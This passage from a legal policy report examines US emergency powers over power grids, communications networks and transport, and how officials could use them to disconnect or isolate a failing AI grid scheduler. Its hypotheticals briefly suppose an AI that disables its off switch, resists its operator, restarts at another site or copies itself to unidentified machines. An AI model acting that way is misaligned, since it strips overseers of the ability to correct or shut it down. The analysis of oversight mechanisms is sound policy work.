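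ERCOT accepted the offer in its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The Department of Energy's resulting *Order No. 202-26-01* let ERCOT direct data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites to run their backup generators or batteries. ERCOT could do so only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 energy emergency, the stage at which a grid operator starts cutting off ordinary customers. An amendment the next day required ERCOT to deploy nearly all its market services first, as its *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) explains. The authority lasted until the end of January 27.

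The order exempted backup generators serving critical needs, including those at hospitals, 911 call centers, air traffic control and water treatment plants. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a generator at a commercial data center that stores a hospital's records, since the hospital may depend on that generator even though it is off-site. Such a data center would want to know whether it is exempt before a storm, because ERCOT might have only minutes to decide whom to call.

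Wright issued similar orders on January 26 for Duke Energy in the Carolinas and, in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, for PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic. After the winter, PJM obtained further backup-generator orders in May, June, July, September and October, and the Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid in the central states, obtained its own in July. Grid operators now have an established way to get data centers off the grid during a shortage.

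These orders are meant to keep data centers running on their own power. A data center that switches to diesel frees up grid electricity for homes, but the AI inside it keeps running. An official who wanted to stop that AI would need a different order.

### Grid security emergencies under section 215A

Congress created section 215A in 2015, in the same law that added the 90-day limit to section 202(c). The president must first give the Energy Secretary a written directive or determination identifying a grid security emergency. The Secretary may then order emergency measures that the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, again without notice or a hearing. The orders can bind companies that own, operate or use that infrastructure. They expire after 15 days unless the Secretary reissues them, which requires a new written finding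 from the president that the emergency continues or that the measures are still necessary. Energy Department regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, set out separate internal procedures for issuing these orders.

The wording of section 215A suits a failing AI system better than that of section 202(c) in one respect. Its term "emergency measures" could naturally include disconnecting software, blocking its network access or running equipment by hand, while section 202(c) refers only to connecting facilities and to generating and moving electricity.

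The definition of a grid security emergency is much narrower. It requires either the occurrence or the imminent danger of one of these:

- a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse, or a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field caused by the sun), that disrupts electronic devices or networks essential to the grid's reliability;
- a direct physical attack on critical electric infrastructure.

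The event must also have significant adverse effects on reliability. In the opening case of the winter grid, the effects are serious enough, and the AI scheduler is plainly the kind of software the definition covers. But if the scheduler misread a change in its weather data, the cause does not qualify, because there was no malicious act or solar storm, and Section 215A would not apply. The event would meet the definition if an intruder had made the scheduler send the same instructions.

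A harder question is whether an AI system that resists its operator can commit a "malicious act". Suppose the scheduler has disabled its off switch and is sending harmful instructions to the plants over the network. A government lawyer could point out that the definition does not say who must commit the act, and that the plants need the same protection as they would from a human hacker. Still, the better reading is probably that malice requires a person who means harm. Congress listed hostile acts and one natural hazard, and it could have added equipment failure if it had wanted to cover every dangerous fault. The government's case would be much stronger if a person had released the AI or instructed it to cause damage.

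Uncertainty about the cause might help the government more than this argument would. On the first evening, engineers may be unable to tell a malfunction from an intrusion. Because the definition includes imminent danger, the president could issue a directive based on credible signs of an attack, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess it within hours. The Secretary could use the next 15 days to isolate the scheduler while investigators looked for an intruder. If they found only a software bug, the government would have a hard time justifying a renewal.

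### Whether section 202(c) fills the gap

Section 202(c) applies when there is an emergency in the electricity supply, even if no one has attacked the grid. A scheduler that holds back power during a freeze can create such an emergency even though the region has enough plants. This fits the phrase "a shortage of electric energy" well, so the government would not need to rely on "other causes". Relying on that phrase would be risky because the D.C. Circuit tied all of the section's authority to inadequate supply.

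| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The Energy Secretary, alone or on request | The president, in writing |
| Trigger | War, or an emergency in the electricity supply | Electronic or physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm |
| What the Secretary can order | Connections, generation, delivery, interchange and transmission | Emergency measures to protect or restore reliability |
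| Time limit | 90 days for orders that may conflict with environmental law, renewable | 15 days, renewable after a new presidential finding |
| AI malfunction with no attacker | Probably covered if it threatens supply | Probably not covered |

The winter failure would also satisfy the Campbell ruling much more easily than Campbell did. The department could say how many megawatts were missing, where, and how soon homes would lose heat. It would still have to explain why the federal government itself needed to act. If the grid operator had already switched the scheduler off and its dispatchers were coping, an order would add little. If the operator asked for help, or if plants in several states were refusing its dispatchers' instructions, the need would be much easier to show. A malfunction that kept everyone supplied but made electricity more expensive by choosing the wrong plants probably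 would not qualify.

What the Secretary could order is less certain. A useful model is the orders for PJM, which direct it to dispatch specified plants and order their operation as necessary to maintain reliability. In the winter case, the Secretary could require named plants to generate at the levels that human dispatchers set by telephone, regardless of the scheduler's instructions. Such an order concerns generation, so it is clearly within the statute, and it would give the dispatchers control of those plants if the plants were able to follow it.

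An order to disconnect the scheduler itself would stretch the wording further. The department could argue that a plant cannot reliably deliver power while faulty software keeps reducing its output, so disconnecting the software is part of requiring delivery. Under its rules, orders are also subject to whatever terms and conditions it specifies. The department has already read its authority broadly in Puerto Rico, where it has repeatedly ordered the public power company to manage vegetation and maintain equipment, work that is not itself transmission but keeps transmission lines available.

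The analogy to clearing trees is helpful but imperfect, because removing a scheduler completely changes how the power company runs its grid. A court that had just warned against sweeping readings of section 202(c) might want more than an analogy. A safer order would direct specific plants to produce specific amounts of power on a dispatcher's instruction, and mention the software only where it would otherwise override that instruction. This order would rely less on the disputed part of the statute, but would still need it if the scheduler could override the dispatchers.

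### The Texas power to cut off large users

Texas created its own legal power in Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025. The law deals mainly with the strain that data centers and other very large users put on the state's grid. Its threshold is 75 megawatts at a single site, though the state's utility commission may lower it for some purposes. A large AI data center can use several times that much.

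The local utility must prepare a plan for cutting power to any large user that connects after December 31, 2025, and any necessary equipment must be installed before the connection goes live. In a severe shortage, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells utilities how much demand to remove. The utility can then cut a data center's power to help meet that amount, coordinating with the customer where feasible. Certain critical industrial users and natural gas facilities are exempt.

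A separate provision applies to large users with substantial backup generation. Once ERCOT has used up nearly all its market services, it can have the utility require those users to reduce their demand or switch to their own generators. The law also provides for a program that pays large users to volunteer reductions in advance.

This overlaps heavily with the January federal order, but their legal effects differ. A Texas law can require a data center to run its diesel generators but cannot excuse the owner from a federal air pollution permit, whereas an order under section 202(c) can do both. The federal order could also reach older data centers that had no equipment for remote disconnection.

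For an official worried about AI, the most useful feature of the Texas law may be the switch it puts in place, which the utility controls and has planned to use. But ERCOT can legally use the switch only during an electricity shortage, so it could not cut off a data center for running a dangerous model when supply is ample. The law also gives the state no authority over the data center's generators once the grid supply is off.

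### Cutting off a 300-megawatt data center

Suppose a utility disconnects a data center from the grid during a power shortage. The data center normally draws 300 megawatts. Of that, 200 megawatts runs cloud services for businesses and public agencies, with batteries and diesel generators as backup. The other 100 megawatts trains AI models and has no backup, because the owner decided that an interrupted training run would cost less than more generators.

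| Time after the cutoff | What happens at the data center |
|---|---|
| At once | The 100 megawatts of training stops, and batteries carry the computers that run cloud services |
| Within about a minute | Diesel generators start and take over the 200 megawatts of cloud services, including their cooling |
| After 48 hours | The fuel tanks run dry and the cloud services stop, unless trucks have refilled the tanks |

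The training run loses any progress since it last saved a copy of the model. The owner can resume from that copy when the power returns or move it to another site. If the generators fail to start, the cloud services last only as long as the batteries, perhaps five minutes.

The two days of fuel are an assumption, but backup power on this scale depends heavily on deliveries. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so 200 megawatts of backup would use about 336,000 gallons a day, or about 45 truckloads of 7,500 gallons each. In an ice storm, the trucks might not arrive. Officials could help by issuing a priority order for fuel under the Defense Production Act, though hospitals running on diesel would presumably need the same trucks.

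Cutting off the data center frees 300 megawatts, enough for 75,000 homes if each uses 4 kilowatts on a freezing evening. Other customers should keep their power if the data center has its own connection to the high-voltage network. If it shares a substation with a neighborhood, a poorly handled disconnection could black out the neighborhood too. Few cloud customers would notice anything while the data center runs on its backup generators. Once the generators stop, a clinic might lose its appointment system and a trucking company its route planning, unless they had arranged for another data center to take over.

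Stopping the whole site at once would also require shutting down the generators and batteries, which neither section 202(c) nor the Texas law is written for. Even a complete shutdown might only move the AI to another site, because cloud providers often design their services to restart elsewhere when one site fails.

Suppose the grid's AI scheduler runs in this data center. The region needs 20,000 megawatts and its plants could supply 23,000, but the scheduler is holding them at 18,500, which leaves a shortage of 1,500. Cutting off grid power to the data center reduces demand to 19,700 and the shortage to 1,200. But the scheduler keeps running on diesel and limiting the plants' output, so the region doesn't regain control of them.

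If officials also shut down the generators, the scheduler stops. The plants might then stay at the last output levels it sent them, still totaling 18,500 megawatts. If demand rose by another 500 megawatts over the next hour, the shortage would reach 1,700 megawatts, more than before officials intervened. Dispatchers would have to raise the plants' output themselves to end the shortage, so it makes sense to test whether the plants accept dispatchers' instructions before cutting the scheduler's power. If the scheduler is actively overriding those instructions, however, dispatchers may have to disconnect it first and accept a larger blackout while they take over.

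## Controlling or closing communications networks, and whether the power reaches the cloud

A scheduler running on diesel generators can hold back a region's power plants only while its instructions reach them, so officials could cut its connection and leave its computers on. The main federal power over communications networks is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president give some messages priority and close or take control of radio stations and wire networks. Congress wrote it for broadcasters, telephones and telegraphs, and it is unclear how much of a cloud company it covers.

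### Separate triggers for radio and wires

The U.S. Code prints the section under the heading "War powers of President", but the radio power does not require a war.

| Power | When the president can use it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Subsection (a): make carriers give essential messages priority | While the United States is engaged in a war | When the war ends |
| Subsection (c): close radio stations, or have a government department use or control them | After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve US neutrality | The section sets no date |
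| Subsection (d): close wire facilities, or have a government department use or control them | After proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress resolves to end it |

The president must also find the action necessary for national security or defense. Subsections (c) and (d) also let him suspend or amend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry. Subsection (b) forbids anyone from obstructing communications by physical force or threats during a war, and lets the president use troops to prevent this.

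The radio and wire powers have different triggers, and the difference could decide whether the government can act at all. Mobile phone networks use radio, so Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* places them under the looser power, which needs only a proclaimed national emergency. Grid companies send instructions to their plants over radio links and fiber-optic cable. If a bug in the scheduler's weather data made it fail in peacetime, the president could close a microwave link to a plant but not a cable doing the same job. India's telecommunications law, by contrast, lets the government take over a network in any public emergency.

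Congress may not be able to end wire control early by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for approval. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) explained that the two houses could end it this way. But in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change legal rights without presenting the measure to the president. A president who wanted to keep control of the wires would probably rely on that ruling.

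Under subsection (e), the president decides how much the government owes for using or controlling a facility, and Congress appropriates the money. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more. The subsection covers only use and control, so the owner of a network that the government merely closed would need another basis for a claim, such as the Constitution's protection of property.

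A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000. An individual faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The penalties are much higher for anyone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The president has delegated most of these powers to the director of the White House science office, but the director can use them only after the president has made the required proclamations and findings.

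### The 1918 takeover of telephones and telegraphs

The U.S. government has taken over the country's telephone system once, for a year from midnight on July 31, 1918. It had started with milder measures in April 1917, when President Wilson barred telegraph, telephone and cable companies from carrying messages abroad, with some exceptions, under *Executive Order No. 2604* (1917). Two days later he ordered the government to take over the radio stations it needed and close the others, according to RF Cafe, a radio engineering site.

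Congress authorized the telephone takeover in a joint resolution of July 16, 1918, which let the president seize wire systems and operate them for the duration of the war. Officials had warned of spies and of a strike by telegraph workers. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that Wilson promised to use the power only if there was a strike, but he proclaimed the takeover six days after the resolution passed.

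The Post Office, which Wilson put in charge, had no experience of running a telephone network and too few administrators to learn quickly. On August 1 Postmaster General Albert Burleson told the companies to carry on as usual and their employees to keep reporting to the same managers. In December he handed operations to a board consisting entirely of industry executives. Janson and Yoo describe the takeover as closer to a change of management than a change of ownership, though even the management of the exchanges may have changed little. A vice president of AT&T, the largest telephone company, later told Congress that Burleson had not interfered in its operations.

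In one dispute, possession did let Burleson replace obstructive management within months. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its transatlantic cables with those of its rival, Western Union, he put Western Union in charge of them. Commercial Cable kept resisting, so in March 1919 he removed its officers and directors from any supervisory role and installed a telephone executive from his operating board. He could do this only because the industry had other people who knew how to run cables. If a cloud company refused to disconnect a failing AI system, a government would also need to find people who could run the company's systems, perhaps at a competitor.

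The takeover was expensive and unpopular. Burleson approved rate increases worth about $50 million, and state regulators won injunctions against some of them in ten states. The Supreme Court overturned the injunctions in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), ruling that Congress's war power covered even local telephone rates. The Treasury still had to pay about $13 million to cover the system's losses. By then the companies, their unions and the state regulators wanted private control back. The government returned the wires at midnight on July 31, 1919, nearly nine months after the fighting stopped.

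### Selective control in the Second World War

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the 1918 resolution had lapsed and section 706 covered only radio closures and takeovers. In December 1941 the House committee recommended adding wire communications. It argued that the country had several thousand independent telephone companies and that the military might need a particular line too urgently to negotiate for it. It also stressed that no agency planned to take over communications in general. Congress added the wire power in January 1942.

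*Executive Order 9089* (Roosevelt, 1942) gave the power to a board of communications, military and other officials. The board could designate specific facilities, or whole classes of them, for "use, control, supervision, inspection or closure" by a government agency. Owners and employees were to keep operating the facilities unless the board decided otherwise. The order allowed the government to take over or close a facility only where national security and the war effort required it.

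President Roosevelt cited section 706 in his wartime order. The National Archives' *Records of the Board of War Communications* describes how the board controlled the use of radio and wires, directed the closing of stations and facilities, and set priorities for defense messages. Amateur radio operators stayed off the air until November 1945, and President Truman abolished the board in 1947. This wartime record contradicts JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by a telecommunications lawyer, which states that no president has invoked section 706.

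These precedents are old, but they show that a president can use the section selectively, for one line or one type of station, and leave the existing staff in place. In 1942, the switchboard operators who stayed could connect calls by hand if the equipment failed. Staff who stay at a cloud company today may be unable to do the work of the software they oversee.

### The "kill switch" dispute

Section 706 attracted little attention for decades, until senators began drafting laws on cyberattacks. One proposal, from Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe, would have let the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites, as CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) reported. In June 2010 Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a different bill, S. 3480, which would have let the president order emergency measures to protect critical infrastructure.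 Critics said it would create an internet "kill switch". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, worried that it authorized limits on traffic on private systems.

Lieberman replied that the president already had something close to a kill switch. In a statement published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, he said that section 706 "arguably" let the president take over or shut down much of the nation's communications. Philip Reitinger, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, had been more cautious, testifying to the committee that the government believed it *may* have authority to direct companies in a cyber emergency under section 706 and other laws he did not specify.

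In its report, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the committee read section 706 as letting the president take over wire communications or shut a network down, but doubted that he could order anything less, such as blocking one piece of malicious traffic. It also doubted that he could order a company outside the communications industry, such as a power plant operator, to protect its own network. S. 3480 would have allowed such orders if they were the least disruptive measures necessary. They would have expired after 30 days unless the president extended them, and Congress would have had to approve any extension beyond 120 days. The bill would have expressly barred the president from taking over infrastructure.

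S. 3480 never became law. In 2011 its sponsors introduced a version stating that no federal official could shut down the internet, even under section 706, but Congress did not pass that either. The debate resumed in July 2012, when President Obama issued an order reorganizing emergency communications duties among federal agencies. The order delegated powers under section 706 but could not change the conditions for using them.

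The gap the committee identified therefore remains. If the AI scheduler were sending harmful instructions over a shared network, the sensible order would be to block only those instructions. Section 706 refers to closing, using or controlling a facility, but not to filtering its traffic.

### Is a data center a wire facility?

For wires, the power extends to "any facility or station for wire communication". The *Communications Act of 1934* defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by "wire, cable, or other like connection". The definition also covers the facilities, equipment and services "incidental to such transmission", including the receipt, forwarding and delivery of messages. Fiber-optic cable easily fits this definition. The processors at the end of the cable are harder to classify, because a cloud company both carries data and computes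 with it.

The long dispute over broadband's legal status settles less than it might seem to. The FCC has repeatedly changed its position on whether broadband is a telecommunications service, whose providers it can regulate as common carriers (businesses that must serve everyone on fair terms), or an information service, which is largely exempt from those rules. The Supreme Court upheld the information-service label for cable internet in 2005, in the *Brand X* case. The D.C. Circuit upheld the telecommunications-service label for broadband in 2016, then the information-service label in 2019. In January 2025 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that broadband providers offer an information service and struck down the FCC's latest attempt to treat them as common carriers.

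That ruling matters most for the priority power in subsection (a), which applies only to a "carrier". While the ruling stands, the president would struggle to use that power to put government data first on an ordinary broadband connection, even in wartime. A cloud company selling computing and storage looks even less like a carrier. An agency that wanted its computing done first would be better off with a rated order under the Defense Production Act.

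Subsection (d) does not mention carriers. The House committee of 1941 pointed out that companies in other businesses owned thousands of miles of wire, and treated this as a reason to grant the power. In *Brand X*, the Supreme Court also accepted that the FCC could have some authority over information services as a form of interstate communication. A cloud company is therefore not exempt from the wire power just because it is not a carrier, and the better test is what each part of its business does.

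| Part of the cloud company | What it does | Is it a facility for wire communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber between data centers | Carries data | Almost certainly |
| Routers and switches | Receive data and forward it | Almost certainly |
| Email servers | Hold messages and deliver them | Probably |
| Storage for a hospital's records | Keeps files until someone asks for them | Doubtful |
| Processors running the grid scheduler | Calculate how much each plant should produce | Probably not |

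The government could argue that computing and communication are inseparable here, because the scheduler's calculations are useful only if the network carries them to the plants, and the plants would have nothing to receive if the processors stopped. It could also argue that a data center is a single "facility", so the president would not have to determine which machines are sending messages and which are computing.

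The trouble with this argument is that the scheduler's computing is not "incidental" to transmission. An email server's computing is incidental because the server exists to deliver messages. With the scheduler, the company sends data over the network to get the calculation done, so the transmission is incidental to the computing. Similarly, the power to close a teleprinter line in 1942 would hardly have covered the printing press of a newspaper that received its stories over that line.

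The D.C. Circuit has read the definition similarly. In 2005 it struck down an FCC rule that would have required digital televisions to recognize a copy-protection signal in broadcasts. The FCC argued that the sets were apparatus incidental to transmission, but the court held that it could not regulate what they did once the transmission was over. The scheduler's calculations also fall outside transmission, because they happen before any instruction goes out. The case concerned the FCC's peacetime authority, and a court might be more generous to a president during a war, but it would be interpreting the same definition.

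Wartime deference may not help the government much in arguing that the power reaches the cloud. In *Dakota Central*, the Supreme Court refused to examine whether the president had abused his discretion, but it distinguished this from a claim that he lacked the power altogether. A judge might therefore accept the president's judgment that there was a threat of war, yet still decide whether a rack of processors is a wire facility. The major questions doctrine would also favor reading that term narrowly.

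The radio power is another possible, though unpromising, route into the data center. Besides radio stations, subsection (c) covers devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and are suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 Institute for Law & AI study led by Charlie Bullock, suggests that this could arguably include most of the computers and data centers used to build and run AI. A president would then need only a national emergency to use the power on them. But the study describes such a use as unprecedented and unlikely, and says courts would probably not accept this reading.

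That doubt is well founded, because Congress added the device language in 1951 to deal with equipment whose signals an enemy might use to navigate. A server emits some stray radiation, but a pilot could not use it to navigate from five miles away. To bring the data center within the subsection, the government would have to argue that an AI model is a navigational aid because it can plan a route, but route planning has little to do with the radiation the device emits.

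### Civil liberties and emergency coordination

Civil-liberties groups worry that a president could exploit uncertainty about how far section 706 extends before a court could rule. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) draws on records from the George W. Bush administration's review of draft emergency orders, which presidents keep secret even from Congress. At least one of the drafts was designed to carry out section 706, and the administration apparently added three more. A national security official called the statute "very broad" in a note. The Brennan Center warns that a president could interpret "wire communication" to include the internet and claim the power to shut much of it down.

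Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, similarly said in *Commissioner Rosenworcel Remarks at State of the Net conference* that a president who wanted to shut down the internet or cut off one service would need only an opinion from the attorney general that section 706 allowed it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* warns that officials could use the priority power to slow online forums they considered hostile, or the data centers behind them. It also notes that the Act does not define "war".

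A bill from Representatives Anna Eshoo and Morgan Griffith would have required the president to notify Congress within 12 hours of a shutdown. The order would have lapsed after 48 hours without approval from three-fifths of each house, including a quarter of the minority party in each, according to Next TV's *Bill Would Check POTUS Power Over Networks*. Congress has not adopted these limits, and it last changed the section's substance in 1951.

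The argument for keeping some emergency power is the one the House committee made in 1941, that many companies own the network and the government may not have time in a crisis to negotiate with each of them. A modern network may need even more coordination, because if one company blocks a harmful system's traffic while a neighboring company keeps carrying it, the data can take another path. Someone may have to tell both companies to act together, since each may be unwilling to cut off paying customers on its own authority.

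That is a good argument for letting officials order companies to block specific traffic, but a weak one for letting them shut down whole networks. A broad shutdown would cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the AI, as well as the engineers trying to fix it. Limits like those in the Eshoo–Griffith bill would still have allowed a quick, targeted response, since the president could have acted first and sought approval afterward. The Senate committee's preferred reform, a clear power to take narrower steps, would also have made the broader power less tempting to use.

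### Cutting the scheduler's connection

In this scenario, the president has proclaimed a threat of war, and an intruder has tampered with the scheduler. The scheduler is holding the regional plants' combined output at 18,500 megawatts, while demand is 20,000. Its instructions travel by cable from a cloud data center to 40 plants. The government could close the connection at either end.

Closing the network connection at the data center takes one order. It also avoids the question of whether the processors count as a wire facility, because the cables and routers plainly do. But it disconnects every other customer there, and if the scheduler restarts at another site, the scheduler may be sending instructions to the plants again a few minutes later.

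Closing the connection at the plants takes 40 orders, but it works wherever the scheduler is running, and other cloud customers keep their service. The plants' network equipment should qualify as a wire facility even though a power company is not a carrier, which partly answers the Senate committee's doubt about companies outside the communications industry. The government could only close the plant's connection, however, and could not tell the company how to run its turbines.

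Neither closure would end the shortage by itself, just as cutting the scheduler's power would not. Dispatchers would have to telephone the plants to ask for more power, and plant staff would need to be able to raise output by hand. If the telephones used the same cables, the closure would cut off those calls too. Officials should therefore test a separate voice line to every plant before closing anything.

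The grid company can unplug its own equipment without an order from the president or a proclaimed threat of war. The president's power matters when the company refuses, or when the connection belongs to someone else who fears being sued. It is least useful against an AI system that has copied itself to machines nobody has identified. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, notes that the internet is decentralized by design and has no single place to shut it down.

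### Using the network without closing it

The power to "use or control" a network could be more precise than the power to close it. A department that controls a network can presumably do what the owner could, including blocking the scheduler's instructions and keeping a channel open for the dispatchers. The Senate committee doubted that section 706 allowed a lesser order of this kind, but Roosevelt's 1942 order suggests a way to get much the same result. The president could put a few routers under a department's control, leave the company's engineers at work, and have the department tell them which traffic to block.

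If a company objected that this is really a filtering order, the government could reasonably answer that the statute allows control of a facility "under such regulations as he may prescribe" and does not require a department to replace the staff or run every part of the business. The government would have to pay just compensation, which an order to close the same equipment would not clearly require. The arrangement would be easier to defend if it covered only the equipment needed to isolate the scheduler and ended once the plants were safe.

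Controlling the network would still not give the department control of the scheduler. If the processors fall outside the definition of wire communication, the department could stop the software's instructions from leaving the building but could not demand the right to repair the software or install another version. Even if the processors fell within the definition, the department would need the passwords and people who understood the system. When the government took over the telephone exchanges in 1918, it got the operators too. A cloud company's engineers could help the department reroute traffic, but they would not know how to balance a regional grid, and the dispatchers who might know work for a different company.

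## Calling up aircraft and ships, and directing driverless vehicles

When the US military calls up an airliner, the airline sends its own pilots and mechanics, so the government does not have to find people to fly it. Most emergency transport powers work in a similar way, with officials choosing where an aircraft, ship or train goes and the company that runs it supplying the crew. This arrangement is less dependable when software assigns the crews, and driverless cars have no crew for a company to supply.

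### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet bargain

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) consists of passenger and cargo aircraft that US airlines promise to the military for emergencies. The government created it in 1951, after the Berlin airlift showed that military aircraft alone might not carry enough. Airlines join voluntarily by signing contracts and in return get preference for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business.

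The program's legal foundation is the Defense Production Act, according to *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, a guide from Air Mobility Command, the Air Force organization that uses the aircraft. If the Act's main powers lapse on December 11, airlines would probably still have to provide the aircraft they had pledged by contract. The government would find it harder to compel an airline that had never signed a contract.

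The military asks for volunteers first. Airlines in the program have helped carry aid for Ukraine and Israel, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024) notes, without the military having to activate the fleet. If volunteers cannot cover the shortfall, the head of U.S. Transportation Command can activate the fleet with the Defense Secretary's approval. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major regional war, and Stage III for national mobilization. Once the military assigns a mission, the airline has 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage, to ready an aircraft and a qualified crew.

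General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, told the Senate in March 2026 that the Civil Reserve Air Fleet had grown to 29 carriers, the most on record, and that activating it would add 253 commercial aircraft to the military's long-distance airlift (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, Reed, 2026). The 521st Air Mobility Operations Wing's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* listed 450 aircraft from 24 carriers in August 2021. The two aircraft counts probably measure different things, because the older one includes 145 aircraft for shorter international routes and 37 for domestic ones. Its other 268 aircraft are long-range, and that number is the closer match for Reed's 253.

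The Pentagon has activated the fleet for three crises, and there appears to have been no activation in 2026.

| Activation | Stage | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait | I | About 40 |
| January 1991, as the Gulf War began | II | More than 100 in total |
| February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq | I | About 50, all for passengers |
| August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul | I | 18 |

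Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the 18 aircraft in 2021 included three each from American Airlines and the cargo carrier Atlas Air. They carried evacuees onward from bases elsewhere and did not fly into Kabul. This freed military aircraft for the dangerous part of the journey.

### What the airline keeps

Activation is a fairly gentle form of reallocation. It changes which missions an aircraft flies, but the airline still supplies the crew, maintains the aircraft and runs each flight under ordinary federal aviation rules. The airline also keeps what Air Mobility Command calls a "first right of refusal based on operational risk", so it can turn down a mission it considers too dangerous.

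The airline's software stays in place too. Large airlines use it to match crews with aircraft while keeping pilots within the legal limits on their working hours, and it has failed at two airlines in the reserve fleet. In December 2022 a winter storm scattered Southwest's crews, and the airline's scheduling software could not keep up with the changes. Staff tried to rebuild the schedule by telephone, but Southwest canceled more than 16,000 flights. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Delta's crew-tracking system took days to catch up, and Delta canceled about 7,000 flights. Both airlines had working aircraft and pilots to fly them, but had lost track of where the pilots were.

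Calling up aircraft during such a failure might still work for the military, which needs so few flights, but it would not repair the software. Suppose an airline has pledged 20 of its 600 aircraft, and each would make one long flight a day. A few experienced schedulers could assign crews to those 20 flights with a telephone and a spreadsheet. The other 580 aircraft each make four short flights a day, or 2,320 in all, and every delay affects the crews for later flights. The public would still be waiting for the software, perhaps with fewer schedulers working on the recovery.

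Before a crisis, the government could require each airline, as a condition of its contract, to show that it can schedule its pledged aircraft by hand. Military inspectors already examine each airline's aircraft, training, crew qualifications and maintenance before it gets a contract, and officials review its performance every six months. An airline that disliked the new requirement could leave the program, but the Pentagon probably has some room to bargain because a record number of carriers have signed up. The requirement would protect only the pledged aircraft unless the airline chose to practice on a larger scale.

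### Taking a ship and finding a crew

Shipping companies have a similar bargain with the government, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA). US-flag companies commit a share of their capacity, rising over three stages to at least half, and in return get priority for peacetime military cargo. "Intermodal" means the commitment can include trucks, trains and port services as well as ships. Much as with the airlines, the head of Transportation Command activates the agreement, with the Defense Secretary's approval, when the military cannot get enough shipping by ordinary means. Reed told the Senate that in wartime VISA would provide more than 95% of the capacity for resupplying forces with dry cargo by sea. The companies keep running their ships, so VISA also only reallocates capacity.

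Under 46 U.S.C. 56301, the Transportation Secretary may requisition, buy or charter a ship that is owned by US citizens, registered in the United States or being built there. The president must first proclaim a national emergency, or proclaim that the security of the national defense makes the step advisable. The government must pay just compensation. Once it has control of the ship, it can decide who operates it and could, in principle, remove a faulty navigation system.

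The statute does not cover mariners, though, and Reed describes their supply as limited. Government-owned and commercial ships draw on the same civilian crews. To reduce the risk of a shortage, the Navy maintains a Strategic Sealift Officer Force of reservists with civilian maritime credentials and military training. A federal program also offers students up to $64,000 toward their costs at the six state maritime academies. A similar reserve of grid dispatchers, trained before an emergency, would make taking possession of a power company much more useful.

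Even a fully crewed ship depends on software ashore. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk. Its ships could still sail, but staff at some of its port terminals could not tell which containers to unload or where to send them. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in roughly ten days, while employees handled much of the cargo by hand. A government that requisitioned a Maersk container ship that week would have had a working ship but no easy way to sort its cargo.

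### Wartime control and emergency rail orders

The broadest federal transport power is 10 U.S.C. 2644. In wartime, it lets the president, acting through the Defense Secretary, take possession and control of all or part of any transportation system and exclude other traffic as far as necessary. The statute descends from the 1916 law that President Wilson used to take over the railroads in December 1917. Its phrase "any system of transportation" is broad enough to cover an airline, a port or a fleet of driverless trucks. In wartime the government could lawfully remove a failing AI system from any of them, but it would still need people to do the AI's work.

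The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates the business side of railroads, has a narrower power that it can use in peacetime. Under 49 U.S.C. 11123, the board can act when a shortage of equipment, congestion, an unauthorized shutdown or another "failure of traffic movement" creates an emergency with substantial harm to shippers or to a region's rail service. It can reroute traffic, give some freight priority and require railroads to share tracks. An order lasts up to 30 days unless the board extends it. In June 2022 the board reallocated rail service by ordering Union Pacific to give priority to corn for Foster Farms, a poultry company that was running out of feed, but Union Pacific still ran the trains.

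The board can also direct one railroad to operate another's lines, one of the few federal step-in powers over infrastructure. Its predecessor used an earlier version of this power in 1979, after a strike stopped the bankrupt Rock Island railroad. It directed the Kansas City Terminal Railway to run the lines, and the company did so until early 1980. If an AI system that dispatched trains failed and its owner had no one to replace it, the board could bring in a railroad that still had human dispatchers. Those dispatchers would need to learn the lines, and the signals might accept commands only from the failed system.

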